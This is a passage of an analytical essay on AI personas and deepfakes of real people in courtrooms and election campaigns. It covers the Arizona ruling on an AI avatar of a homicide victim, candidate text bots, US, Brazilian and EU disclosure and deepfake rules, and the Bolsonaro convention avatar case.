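The phrase "undue emotional weight", which headlines attributed to the court, came from Horcasitas's argument. He also argued that the lifelike recreation gave Wales's words an authority they didn't deserve. The state replied that the video reflected what Wales, who was close to her brother, believed he would have said. It was also consistent with something Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read out at the hearing. According to Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family both argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different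 from other videos families show.

The three judges based their decision on reliability. They compared the video with photographs of a police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona murder case, *State v. Rose*. Those photographs had come close to being unfair, but they recorded something that happened. The judges wrote that the video was "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They objected that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own opinions. They found the genuine footage of Pelkey within the video acceptable.

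An older practice makes that distance easier to see. In 56 BC the Roman lawyer Cicero, defending a client, spoke as Appius Claudius, who had been dead for two centuries, to scold one of his descendants for her morals. The jurors presumably enjoyed the performance, but they could see that Cicero was speaking. When her brother's likeness delivered Wales's script, the court could no longer see whose opinion it was hearing.

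The judges also wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error," referring to a line in which the avatar undercut its own opening notice by calling the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. It is therefore unclear whether they would have accepted a more modest script. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, interprets the ruling more broadly, to mean that disclosing that the video was artificial didn't cure the problem of attributing the words to Pelkey. The ruling goes further than the response of New York appeal judges, who in 2025 rejected an AI avatar that a man had sent to argue his case. Those judges complained that they had been misled, because nobody had told them that the speaker was artificial (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

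The Pelkey video is hard to call manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, since Wales hid neither the technology nor the author. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge, as anyone who speaks at a sentencing does. Noggle's account better supports calling it manipulation, because Lang apparently came to believe something about Pelkey that nobody knew to be true.

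In WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*, the law professor Maura Grossman saw no major problem with the video because a judge, not a jury, was watching. Jessica Gattuso, the family's lawyer, compared it to a slideshow. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, thought courts should require families to show such videos to both sides in advance. An advance showing would have given Lamm time to object, but it wouldn't have established what Pelkey thought.

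Lang will also impose the new sentence. Wales says she is ready to read the same script aloud herself. That would come close to testing what the face and voice added, except that Lang has already seen the video.

### Which version of the person counts

A strict parity rule has to specify which version of the principal sets the limit. If the limit is the principal's current abilities, the rule forbids all three personas. Wexton's AI voice would have had to grow fainter as her disease advanced. Khan's persona could not address a rally, so a government could silence an opponent's persona by jailing the opponent. The same would apply to the AI version of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's convicted former president.

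If a persona may be no more charismatic than the person was when they could speak, the parity rule probably allows all three. Wexton's clone sounded like Wexton, and Khan's was stiffer than Khan. Pelkey's brother John told Wales that the video said what Chris would have said, and nobody in the family seems to have found it too charming. Yet a court found that Pelkey's persona had made a man's sentencing unfair, while it is hard to name anyone harmed by Wexton's. The parity rule treats these two personas alike under either baseline.

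A defender could keep the stricter baseline and add exceptions for disability and for prisoners, but a disability exception that restores a person's former voice does nothing for someone who has never spoken clearly. With no old recordings, somebody must choose that person's voice and decide how warm it should be, and parity is no help with either choice. The halting candidate has never been fluent either, and it is difficult to see why losing a good voice should entitle someone to more help than never having had one.

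A duty of fidelity separates the cases better. Wexton meets it, and Khan mostly does, subject to doubts about the notes. Pelkey's video can't meet it, because the duty depends on what the principal would stand by, and he can't tell us. Wexton could have stopped the playback and Khan could have sent word that the speech was wrong, but Pelkey could do neither, and his sister's honesty can't replace that check. People could leave instructions about personas as they leave wills, but hardly anyone would think to specify what to tell their killer. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, told Martinson that a violent crime can also overturn a person's lifelong beliefs. Even a good record of Pelkey's views on forgiveness therefore wouldn't settle what he would have felt about Horcasitas.

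In March 2025 the Arizona Supreme Court began using two AI presenters, "Daniel" and "Victoria", to announce its decisions from scripts that the justices approve. "It's our voice in better-looking people," Chief Justice Ann Timmer told Voice Media Group. The presenters are invented, so there is no real person to whom viewers could wrongly attribute their good looks or the opinions.

Sellitti suggested that an avatar of Pelkey could have read something he wrote about forgiveness while he was alive. The words would then be his, but the delivery would not. Melanie Foote, of Kentucky's public defender agency, worries that AI can attach "inflection or tone or facial expressions that don't belong to that person". A catch in the avatar's voice would change the meaning of a sentence, and Pelkey could not say whether he had meant it that way. When his brother read his words aloud at the hearing, any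 catch in the voice was the brother's.

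## Text bots that speak as the candidate in the United States

Someone who gets a text message can't see who sent it, whereas people who heard Jennifer Wexton's cloned voice in the House could see her at the lectern. A bot that texts as a candidate can therefore outdo the candidate only in wording and availability.

During the 2026 midterm campaigns, companies sold candidates bots that hold conversations by text. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes platforms that train bots to sound like the candidate and talk to thousands of voters at once. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) profiles Ace Parsi, a Democrat who was running for a House seat in West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block data centers that local people don't want, but he decided to use the bots because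 his campaign tries to make people "feel seen and listened to" and he thought this was another way to do it.

It is hard to say how many campaigns did the same. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told Javaid that clients don't like to go public, partly to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because nobody knows how voters will react. Republican strategists have generally adopted AI faster than Democrats, as Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) also found. But Parsi is a Democrat, and the largest text bot that reporters have described supported a liberal judge.

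### Earlier bots

Campaign chatbots are older than current language models. VentureBeat reports that Mark Kelly's Senate campaign in Arizona said it had engaged more than 180,000 voters on Facebook Messenger in the first month of its program.

In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI to call voters. It introduced itself as Ashley, "an artificial intelligence volunteer", according to *A Democratic campaign deploys the first synthetic AI caller*. iNFOnews reports that some people talked to it at length, but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's phone system. It also made up an answer about food and nutrition, which its makers had tested much less than politics. Ashley was an invented character, so voters would not have taken its manner for Daniels's own.

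Jason Palmer, a little-known businessman, used avatars of himself and beat Joe Biden in the 2024 Democratic caucuses in American Samoa. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* mentions the avatars and the victory together, but Palmer won by 51 votes to 40, and that is too few votes to show that the avatars made a difference.

Dean Phillips's chatbot came from a super PAC, an outside group that supported his campaign against Biden. The start-up Delphi built it with OpenAI's technology, and it told users that it was an AI. In January 2024 OpenAI, whose rules banned political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent, suspended Delphi's account. The bot went offline, though no law required it to. A company's rules can therefore be stricter than the law, but they only constrain people who need that company's model, and free models are now good enough for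 campaigns to use instead.

### From a candidate's website to a reply

Convos, which sells text bots to campaigns, has explained its product more fully than any other vendor. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Convos trains an agent on biographies, platforms, policies and event details that the client provides. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* also lists the candidate's past remarks and favourite talking points.

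Convos's product probably uses a general-purpose language model that consults the campaign's material before it answers. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, says the product differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on data from the client. But a candidate's website is much too short to teach software to write English, let alone to reply "in any language", as Carroll promises. CBS News describes this kind of system as a large language model loaded with approved material and told how to engage voters. When somebody asks about something that isn't in the material, the model may answer with a typical party view, as Mark Sewards's avatar did on Iraq.

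A bot can get the candidate's policies right without sounding like the candidate, and one that only consults a policy page will probably sound like that page. Some vendors aim for more than this. Subtext, a texting company, worked with the AI firm aKillion to build IONCandidate, a product centred on a "candidate persona". An adviser to a campaign that uses the product praises it in CMOtech for "ensuring the candidate's voice is heard across the district".

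A person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the bot takes over when somebody replies. The personal blog tombedor.dev suggests this is because US law requires consent for automated texts to strangers, but not if a human presses the send button. Carroll advises keeping the opening short, with an introduction and a question. The bot then answers replies within about 30 seconds.

Suppose the halting candidate's bot asks a voter what worries them most about the local hospital. The voter writes that their father has waited nine months for a heart operation. The bot can reply that it is sorry, that nine months is far too long and that the candidate will recruit more nurses. It might then ask how the family is coping. The campaign didn't need any information about this voter beforehand, because the voter supplied it. The bot also records the concern, and the campaign can use thousands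 of these records to decide what to talk about next.

Only the sentence about nurses is an argument, so the personal remarks probably affect the voter's feelings about the candidate more than the voter's views on hospitals.

### What voters are told

In spring 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to help elect Chris Taylor, a liberal judge, to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reproduces one message that invited voters to ask about Taylor's record and continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions."

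This bot didn't claim to be Taylor, and "virtual assistant" is a sort of identity label, although the phrase can also mean a human assistant who works remotely. The quoted message didn't include the assistant's purpose. Defend Our Courts said it wanted to help voters "make an informed decision", but it targeted people it identified as undecided with messages supporting one candidate. With an intent disclosure, voters would have been told that the assistant came from a group that wanted Taylor to win.

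Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control what outside groups did. That complicates a duty of fidelity, because the bot answered questions about Taylor's record with answers that weren't Taylor's. If such a bot wrote in the candidate's own voice, it might make a promise that the candidate first heard about from a voter who expected them to keep it.

Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text but, according to Campaigns & Elections, leaves the choice to them. Its other founder, Andrew Missey, says some people write more and have more meaningful conversations when they know they are texting with an AI. This is only an anecdote, but if Convos believes it, the company would lose little by requiring disclosure.

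Its competitors are more critical. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells ordinary political texting, told Javaid that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, though a disclaimer makes it a lot better. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which organises for progressive causes, thinks the risk of false information outweighs the benefits. Both would lose business to the bots, so their opinions call for a little caution. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who gets up to five political texts a day, has no business at stake. She said that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have no idea who was behind it.

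### What the vendors can show

Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000, or a little under 1 percent, had replied. Vector Political reports 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in the first half of 2026, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Santalucia also says that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. Both figures can be true if the firm sends several texts to each person, or if many responses are requests to stop.

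These are the companies' own figures, and they count conversations, not votes. Taylor won easily, so the result doesn't show whether the bot worked. Even if it had persuaded one in ten of the people who replied, a remarkable success, that would have been only about 1,000 votes. Convos's account of Wisconsin should be read as a sales pitch unless it rests on a comparison with similar voters who didn't get the texts.

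As a rough comparison, Northeastern University (2026) reports that ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points over a control group that got none. The same effect on 1.1 million people would mean about 2,750 extra voters, without any AI. This is an effect on turnout, not persuasion, and the extra voters might not all have chosen Taylor. Still, the first text, which a human could have written in a minute, may have mattered as much as the 10,000 conversations.

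The vendors can reasonably point to experiments in which chatbots moved opinions much further than this, but the participants had agreed to talk. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher quoted in The Spokesman-Review, expects it to be "very hard to persuade people even to engage" outside a study, and the reply rates support this. Santalucia says that 10 to 20 percent of the people who do reply exchange ten or more texts and that some talk to the agent for hours.

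### Which laws reach a flattering persona

American law mostly does not regulate personas that candidates have approved. The Federal Election Commission's main rule against impersonation, for example, prohibits candidates from falsely claiming to speak for *another* candidate. KSL counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require labels on them, but these laws differ in what they cover.

| Law | What it covers | Fluent video of a consenting candidate | Text bot writing as a consenting candidate |
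|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Misleading people online about whether they are talking to a bot, in order to deceive them and influence a vote | No | Only if it hides that it is a bot, and possibly not by text message |
| Federal ruling on AI voices | Calls with an AI voice to people who haven't consented | Only if the audio is used in calls | No |
| California's disclaimer law | Campaign committees' ads with AI-made or substantially altered images, audio or video | Yes, it needs a label | No |
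| Texas's deepfake law | Deceptive video in the last 30 days, made to harm a candidate or influence the result | Possibly | No |
| Minnesota's deepfake law | Realistic fakes made without the consent of the person shown | No | No |

Texas's 2019 law has no exception for consent. A campaign that releases a fluent video of its halting candidate intends to influence the result, but it would break the law only if the video showed something that "did not occur in reality" and the campaign meant to deceive. Prosecutors would have more obvious targets. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one, an ad viewed millions of times in which James Talarico appears to sing in a dress.

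The Federal Communications Commission issued the federal ruling in February 2024, shortly after calls in a fake Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. The commission held that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so a campaign generally needs people's consent before it calls their mobile phones with one. Wisconsin Public Radio overstates the ruling when it says it made AI voice calls illegal. Even if a candidate approves a clone of their own voice, a campaign generally can't use it to call voters' mobile phones unless those voters have agreed. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, courts have been free to read the 1991 law differently. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would soon phone voters to persuade them. The rule would apply to those calls, but it doesn't apply to the texts that firms send.

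A campaign can comply with California's 2018 bot law by saying clearly that its bot is a bot, and the law doesn't limit how kind or eloquent the bot may be. The law was written for websites and apps, so it is doubtful whether a plain text message counts as "online". Javaid nevertheless reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may soon require disclosure when campaigns use generative AI to give voters election information. Rules like these are the most likely to apply to text bots, and they require an identity label, which the Wisconsin bot more or less had.

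Congress could also remove the state rules. In a letter published by the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2025), state attorneys general opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because some of those laws stop AI tools from spreading misinformation to voters.

### The free-speech objection

California has tried to do more than require labels. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement in which a cloned voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said this should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. One restricted deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election. The other required large online platforms to remove or label such content. Candidates could still release altered content of themselves if they labelled it. Kohls sued the day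 Newsom signed the laws.

California argued that it was targeting a narrow kind of lie. The first law applied only to people who knew the content was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and only if the content was likely to do harm, such as damaging a candidate's prospects. The state compared such content to defamation, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. It also argued that a convincing fake released just before a vote may spread too fast for anyone to correct.

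Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, accepted that the state has a strong interest in honest elections but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The American tradition is to answer false political speech with more speech, and people who are defamed can already sue. The law also exempted parody only if it carried a label as large as the largest text in the video, which would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. That month he also ruled against the law on platforms, because a federal statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

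The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) reports that California lawmakers were trying again by August 2026. Its first example is an ad in which Newsom operates a robotic party machine that picks the next governor. The ad is also satire, so a new law that covered it would face the same objection.

A ban on flattering personas would probably be even harder to defend than the law Mendez struck down. It would restrict what candidates say about an election, even when it is true, and American courts protect that kind of speech more than almost any other. A candidate could argue that the state was forbidding them to speak fluently. The parity rule has the same problem, and it would also require a government office to rate how charming each candidate is.

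Labeling requirements have a better chance in court. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court let companies spend freely on political ads but upheld the requirement that ads say who paid for them. California's disclaimer law, which the state's campaign regulator enforces, wasn't at issue in Kohls's case. The regulator's chair, Adam Silver, said in *Q&A* (Greenwood, 2026) that AI isn't inherently bad and that people should be told when it is used to deceive. He also mentioned research showing that a label changes how some voters interpret an ad, and said that "that disclaimer is becoming an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker". This is a surprisingly large concession from a regulator, since a label that makes people distrust true statements burdens speech.

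Mendez's argument for answering speech with more speech works fairly well for the halting candidate's video, because rivals can watch it and post a clip of the candidate at last week's town hall. It works badly for text bots, because each conversation is private. If a bot tells 300 people that the candidate will keep the maternity unit open, and tells 300 others that the unit is unsafe, no rival or journalist will know unless the voters compare what they were told. So the strongest argument against regulating deepfakes is weakest for text, which most deepfake laws leave out. Requiring campaigns to publish the bot's instructions and keep transcripts for a regulator to inspect would help without limiting what the candidate can say, though voters might not like their conversations being kept.

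### Simulated attention

People complain that text bots make the candidate seem to care. A video that makes a candidate look warmer is accurate if the candidate is as warm as they appear. But no candidate can give personal attention to ten thousand voters at once, so a bot that gives this impression is misleading no matter which candidate it represents.

People have good reason to value attention from a politician. A candidate who spends ten minutes hearing about your father's operation could have spent that time with someone else, and might take your call after the election. A bot can reply to one voter without taking time from another. A long reply that mentioned details of someone's life used to be a reliable sign that a person had read their message. Susser and colleagues have this kind of ordinary assumption in mind when they explain hidden influence.

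Politicians have long simulated attention. Staff write letters that members of Congress sign, or that a machine signs for them. But somebody in the office usually opened the voter's letter, and most people can recognise a form reply. A better defence of the bots is that campaigns learn from them. If 3,000 people mention the hospital, the candidate may start talking about it. Santalucia calls this "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before", and the claim has substance. But this is closer to an opinion poll than to a conversation. The campaign counts the voter's message, while the voter may believe that someone was moved by it.

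Carroll calls the Convos bot "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", but a volunteer's call also shows voters that someone likes the candidate enough to give up an evening. The Nation (2024) warned that a rich candidate "with no actual base" could buy an army of AI callers. Calling Ashley an "artificial intelligence volunteer" was honest about the technology, but software can't volunteer. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* describes a possible next step in which supporters ask their own AI assistants to write to friends, drawing on years of private messages. The persona would then represent a friend, and the recipient would have even less reason to suspect that AI wrote the message.

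Still, many voters would get no answer without these bots. A candidate for county treasurer may have no staff, and someone who works nights or speaks little English may never meet a canvasser. Schneier on Security's *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot* compares candidate chatbots to "a whistle-stop tour with an appearance in every living room". The comparison flatters the bots, since a candidate on a whistle-stop tour appears in person, but the bots do answer voters' questions.

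The bot can answer it without pretending. It could write "The candidate's plan is to recruit more nurses" without saying it is sorry about the father. It could also tell the voter that nobody on the campaign will read the conversation, but that the campaign counts which issues people raise. A label saying only "virtual assistant" does neither. Limiting the bot to the candidate's own availability would be pointless, because a bot that could answer only forty people a day would be no use to the other voters.

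Campaigns also have a self-interested reason to prefer bots that refer to the candidate in the third person. Rifkin points out that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things". The candidate can apologise for an assistant that does this, but if the bot has been writing as the candidate, a screenshot will make the words look like the candidate's own.

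## Brazil's ban on deepfakes, even with consent

American campaigns can choose whether a bot speaks as the candidate or about the candidate. Brazil's election rules allow only bots that speak about the candidate, and they forbid synthetic video and audio of a candidate even with the candidate's approval.

The rules come from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), whose seven judges run national elections, decide disputes about them and write the detailed campaign regulations. The main one is Resolution 23.610 of 2019. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) added the articles on AI to it, and the court extended them in March 2026, seven months before a general election.

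### Notices and exemptions

Article 9-B requires a notice whenever a campaign uses AI to create, replace, omit or merge images or sounds, or to change their speed. The notice must be prominent and name the technology. Audio advertisements must open with it, pictures must carry it in a watermark, videos must do both, and leaflets must show it on every page. Ken Paxton's advertisement, whose notice appeared twenty seconds in, would have broken this rule. So would a campaign that used AI to speed up a slow speaker without saying so.

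The article exempts three things from the notice: adjustments that improve the quality of image or sound, graphics such as logos, and marketing devices that campaigns customarily use. Its example of a customary marketing device is a montage in which a candidate and a supporter seem to have posed for the same photograph. This exemption is surprising because the picture shows a meeting that may never have happened. Presumably the court thought voters are used to such montages and don't take them literally. If so, the montage isn't hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense.

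The article doesn't specify which adjustments improve the picture and which improve the candidate. In 2024 training slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court in Mato Grosso, removing noise, adjusting focus and correcting light are listed as neutral edits. De-aging and "makeover" are listed under the heading "exceptions to the exception". Campaigns may therefore clean up a recording without telling anyone, but must disclose edits that make the person in it look younger or more attractive.

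This is clearer than anything in the Indonesian ruling and would settle the case of the narrowed jaw. But the slides are teaching material, which judges don't have to follow. Both of their examples concern looks, and neither covers smoothing out a candidate's pauses. By the same logic, that should count as a makeover rather than noise removal, because the pauses come from the candidate and not the microphone.

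### What a notice cannot make legal

The third paragraph of Article 9-B lets campaigns use chatbots and avatars to communicate with people, provided they carry the notice, but forbids any simulation of a conversation with the candidate or another real person. AI Yoon, AI Anno and AI Mark would all have been illegal in a Brazilian campaign, however clearly their names identified them as AI. The rule also covers text-only chatbots, which South Korea's ban does not. A chatbot could still tell a voter what the candidate plans to do about hospital waiting times, but not while posing as the candidate.

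The first paragraph of Article 9-C goes further by forbidding synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice in order to harm or favour a candidacy, "even with authorisation". The ban covers living, dead and fictional people, including invented newsreaders. Still pictures need only the notice. Indonesia's court did nearly the opposite, restricting portraits but not voices.

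Article 9-B exempts clean-up only from the duty to give notice. Article 9-C has no exemptions. Read literally, it might forbid a campaign from using AI to remove the hum from a candidate's voice, though nobody seems to read it that way.

The table applies the rules to things a campaign might want to do:

| Material | Position under Brazil's rules |
|---|---|
| A recording with background noise removed | Allowed without a notice |
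| A photograph that AI has made younger | Allowed with a notice, if judges follow the slides |
| A chatbot that answers questions about the candidate | Allowed with a notice |
| A chatbot that answers as the candidate | Forbidden |
| A realistic video that makes the halting candidate fluent | Forbidden, even if the candidate approves it |
| An obvious cartoon of the candidate | Probably allowed with a notice since September 2026 |

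A campaign that breaks the ban can have its video taken down, and its candidate can be disqualified. The TSE resolution classes a violation as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which candidates lose their registration or, if they have already won, their seat. Judges can add a fine, and the resolution also calls for an inquiry under the criminal provisions of the Electoral Code. TRE-MT's slides, however, describe the loss of a seat as a possibility that judges must weigh for proportionality, not an automatic result. The threat of disqualification is still a well-chosen deterrent, since a campaign may treat a fine as an advertising expense but can't do that with disqualification.

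### The changes of March 2026

The court unanimously approved new rules on 2 March, according to *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026). The most visible is a blackout from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, during which nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) applies the blackout even to content that is labelled and otherwise legal.

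Since Article 9-C already forbids most synthetic video and audio, the blackout mainly extends the ban to things like retouched photographs and cartoons. It is meant to stop such images from appearing the night before a vote, when rivals have no time to respond. It also lasts for a day after the vote, which covers victory speeches like the one in Imran Khan's cloned voice.

Another change lets a judge shift the burden of proof to whoever is responsible for a video if a complainant would find it too difficult to show that somebody manipulated it. That person must then explain how and at which stages they used AI, and show that the information is true. This seems sensible, because the campaign knows how it made the video and its rivals can only guess. It is also a better tool than any detector, though it could burden a small campaign that kept no records of its editing.

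The resolution also bars AI providers from recommending candidates or voicing electoral preferences, even when a user asks. But it does not cover messages that individuals send privately or in closed groups, if the recipients have agreed to receive them. A supporter could therefore probably share a flattering clone of a candidate with relatives on a messaging app. Brazil has mostly chosen not to look for such messages, which South Korean officials struggle to find.

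### An endorsement from house arrest

On 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president at its convention in São Paulo. His father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt and, according to Correio Braziliense (2026), was under house arrest. An AI version of him appeared on screen instead and asked the delegates to "receive with open arms the person I chose to replace me".

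A federation of parties led by the Workers' Party of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva filed a complaint with the electoral court, arguing that the video was a deepfake and that it was illegal campaigning because the official campaign had not begun. The dispute put Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, and Kassio Nunes Marques, the electoral court's president, on opposite sides, according to Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026).

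In the defence quoted by Mac Cord and Souza (2026), Flávio's lawyers said that the campaign had told everyone in the hall that the video was AI, that it was also watermarked as AI, and that the figure was only a "technological puppet" which never explicitly asked for votes. Flávio also defended using AI without the approval of the person it depicts, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Flávio Bolsonaro defende ao TSE uso de IA sem aval* (2026). This is an odd position for someone who has just been endorsed, because an endorsement means something only if the endorser gave it. Few people doubted that Jair Bolsonaro wanted his son to win, but viewers had no way to know whether he had chosen the words.

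### The two votes

On 1 September, the court voted four to three not to punish Flávio. Nunes Marques, who had also drafted the March rules, wrote the leading opinion. According to Abrão (2026), in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*, the reasoning was that the convention was a closed event even though the party streamed it on YouTube, and that support addressed to party members isn't necessarily propaganda aimed at voters. Nunes Marques also found that using AI at a convention did not by itself show an intention to get around the law.

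This decision depended on the audience, not on whether the avatar was realistic, the watermark was clear or Jair Bolsonaro had agreed. If the same file had appeared in a television advertisement a few weeks later, Flávio could have lost his candidacy.

It is hard to separate members from voters when a video is on YouTube, where anyone can watch it and repost a clip. The 2024 resolution also seems to weigh against the majority's view, because its Article 3-C applies the AI rules, where they fit, to "political-electoral content" outside the campaign period, which sounds broader than propaganda. In the majority's defence, a party has to be able to talk to its own members, and a convention happens only once per election. The court also said that streaming a convention doesn't *automatically* turn an endorsement into propaganda, and that judges should look at its content, language, recipients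 and context. Judges could therefore still act against a party that used its convention to produce campaign videos for the general public.

The other vote was five to two, and reports differ on what it decided. According to AP (2026), it defined a deepfake as realistic synthetic content, made with AI or equivalent technology, that creates, reproduces or alters a person's image, voice or speech. Meio News's *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) reports the same definition but says the five-to-two vote limited the ban to electoral propaganda. Both could be true if the judges voted on a definition of deepfakes *in propaganda*. In Meio News's account, Estela Aranha was in the minority on the first vote and the majority on the second, so she presumably agreed that the ban covers only propaganda but thought this video was propaganda.

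The realism requirement came from a proposal that Judge André Mendonça had made a week earlier. *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições* (Fonseca, 2026) describes the proposal as covering audio and video realistic enough to create a false perception of authenticity. According to Meio News, the adopted test is whether the content is realistic enough to simulate a real recording. This difference could decide the case of the halting candidate's video. Under Mendonça's wording, the campaign could argue that a prominent label prevents any false perception of authenticity. But a label shouldn't help under the adopted wording, because the video still simulates a real recording.

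### The election in October

Flávio led the first round on 4 October with about 47 percent of the vote to Lula's 45. Lula won the runoff three weeks later by 51.79 percent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio said it was "impossible" to recognise the result and called for the court to annul it. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) links his challenge to chaos at some polling places after a late decision to extend voting by two hours, not to the avatar.

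No one has shown that the video changed any votes. Voters probably learned little from it, since Flávio's father's support for his campaign was the best-known fact about it. At a rally in late August, Flávio held up a photograph of his father, which raised no legal question.

### Arguments for the ban

Supporters of the ban can argue that labels do too little. The announcement in the hall reached the delegates, but not people who saw a clip later. The watermark could reach those people, but it showed only how the party had made the video, not who wrote the speech. The court evidently doubts labels too, since its blackout applies to labelled content. Aranha has spoken of voters' right to authenticity, according to Meio News' *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA* (2026). Such a right belongs to voters, so a candidate can't waive it by consenting to a video.

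This is why the ban treats harmful and favourable fakes alike. A person wronged by a hostile fake will complain, but nobody in the campaign has any reason to complain about a flattering one, though it may mislead just as many people. The rule also spares judges from having to decide whether a fake is hostile or flattering. In August 2026 the TSE ruled on an AI football video that cheered for "Lula's team", mocked its opponents and showed a figure who, according to the complaint, resembled Flávio. The video attacked one candidate and promoted another, so a rule that covered only attacks would invite lawyers to argue about how much of it was an attack.

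The ban is a small burden for most candidates. They can record a real video on a phone in an afternoon, and they may still use AI to write the script, clean up the sound and answer voters in the third person.

### Arguments against it

The ban mainly burdens candidates who can't record themselves speaking. Article 9-C has no exception for speech impairments, so a Brazilian candidate in Jennifer Wexton's position couldn't use a clone of her own earlier voice in an advertisement. The realism test would probably allow a robotic text-to-speech voice, because nobody would mistake it for a recording, but it would prohibit a voice that sounded like the candidate. A lifelike synthetic sign-language interpreter might also break the rule, since the ban covers fictional people. None of these uses misleads voters about the candidate's character.

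The ban is also stricter than any argument about charisma requires. Brazil forbids a realistic persona even if it speaks as haltingly as the person it represents, which would satisfy the parity rule, or says only what that person has approved, which would satisfy a duty of fidelity.

The rule's scope is also unclear. Coura, de Liz and Gomes, specialists in electoral law, argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rule treats similar cases inconsistently. One article permits synthetic content with a notice, and the next forbids deepfakes altogether. That division was easier to apply when making a deepfake meant altering existing footage. Generative AI can now produce the same result without any footage, so the same clip may seem to fall under both articles.

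The court's September definition reduced the overlap but moved the boundary mid-campaign. TRE-MT had taught in its 2024 slides that synthetic content must not involve images of humans. A campaign that followed this advice would have avoided even an obvious caricature of its candidate, then learned five weeks before the vote that rivals could probably use one. "Realistic" is a matter of degree, like "excessively" in Indonesia, so the court will have to judge each video separately.

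An exception for impaired speech would be easier to define. Candidates in Brazil already register their websites and social media profiles with the electoral courts before using them in a campaign. A candidate who had lost their voice could register a voice clone in the same way, along with the old recordings used to make it, and officials could compare the two before voters heard the clone.

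## What AI labels change: the European rule and the experiments

Brazil's electoral court forbids realistic synthetic videos of candidates even if they carry a notice, while the European Union relies on the notice. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required chatbot makers and campaigns to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It doesn't limit how charming the AI may be, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how people use that information.

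### Who has to tell whom

The Act separates providers, who build an AI system, from deployers, who use it. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are talking to an AI, unless that is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. People must get this information by their first contact with the chatbot or the deepfake. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), providers must also mark AI output in a form that software can detect.

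The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. This definition applies whether or not the person shown consented. The halting candidate's campaign would therefore have to label the fluent video, even though the candidate approved all of it. A supporter who made the same video at home as a hobby would not have to label it, because the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

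The rules for text are looser. A deployer has to label AI-written text only if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, the text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A candidate can read out a speech written by a language model without telling anyone. A bot that texts voters falls under the chatbot rule, so voters must be able to tell that it is an AI. But unlike Brazil's rules, the Act doesn't stop the bot from writing as the candidate.

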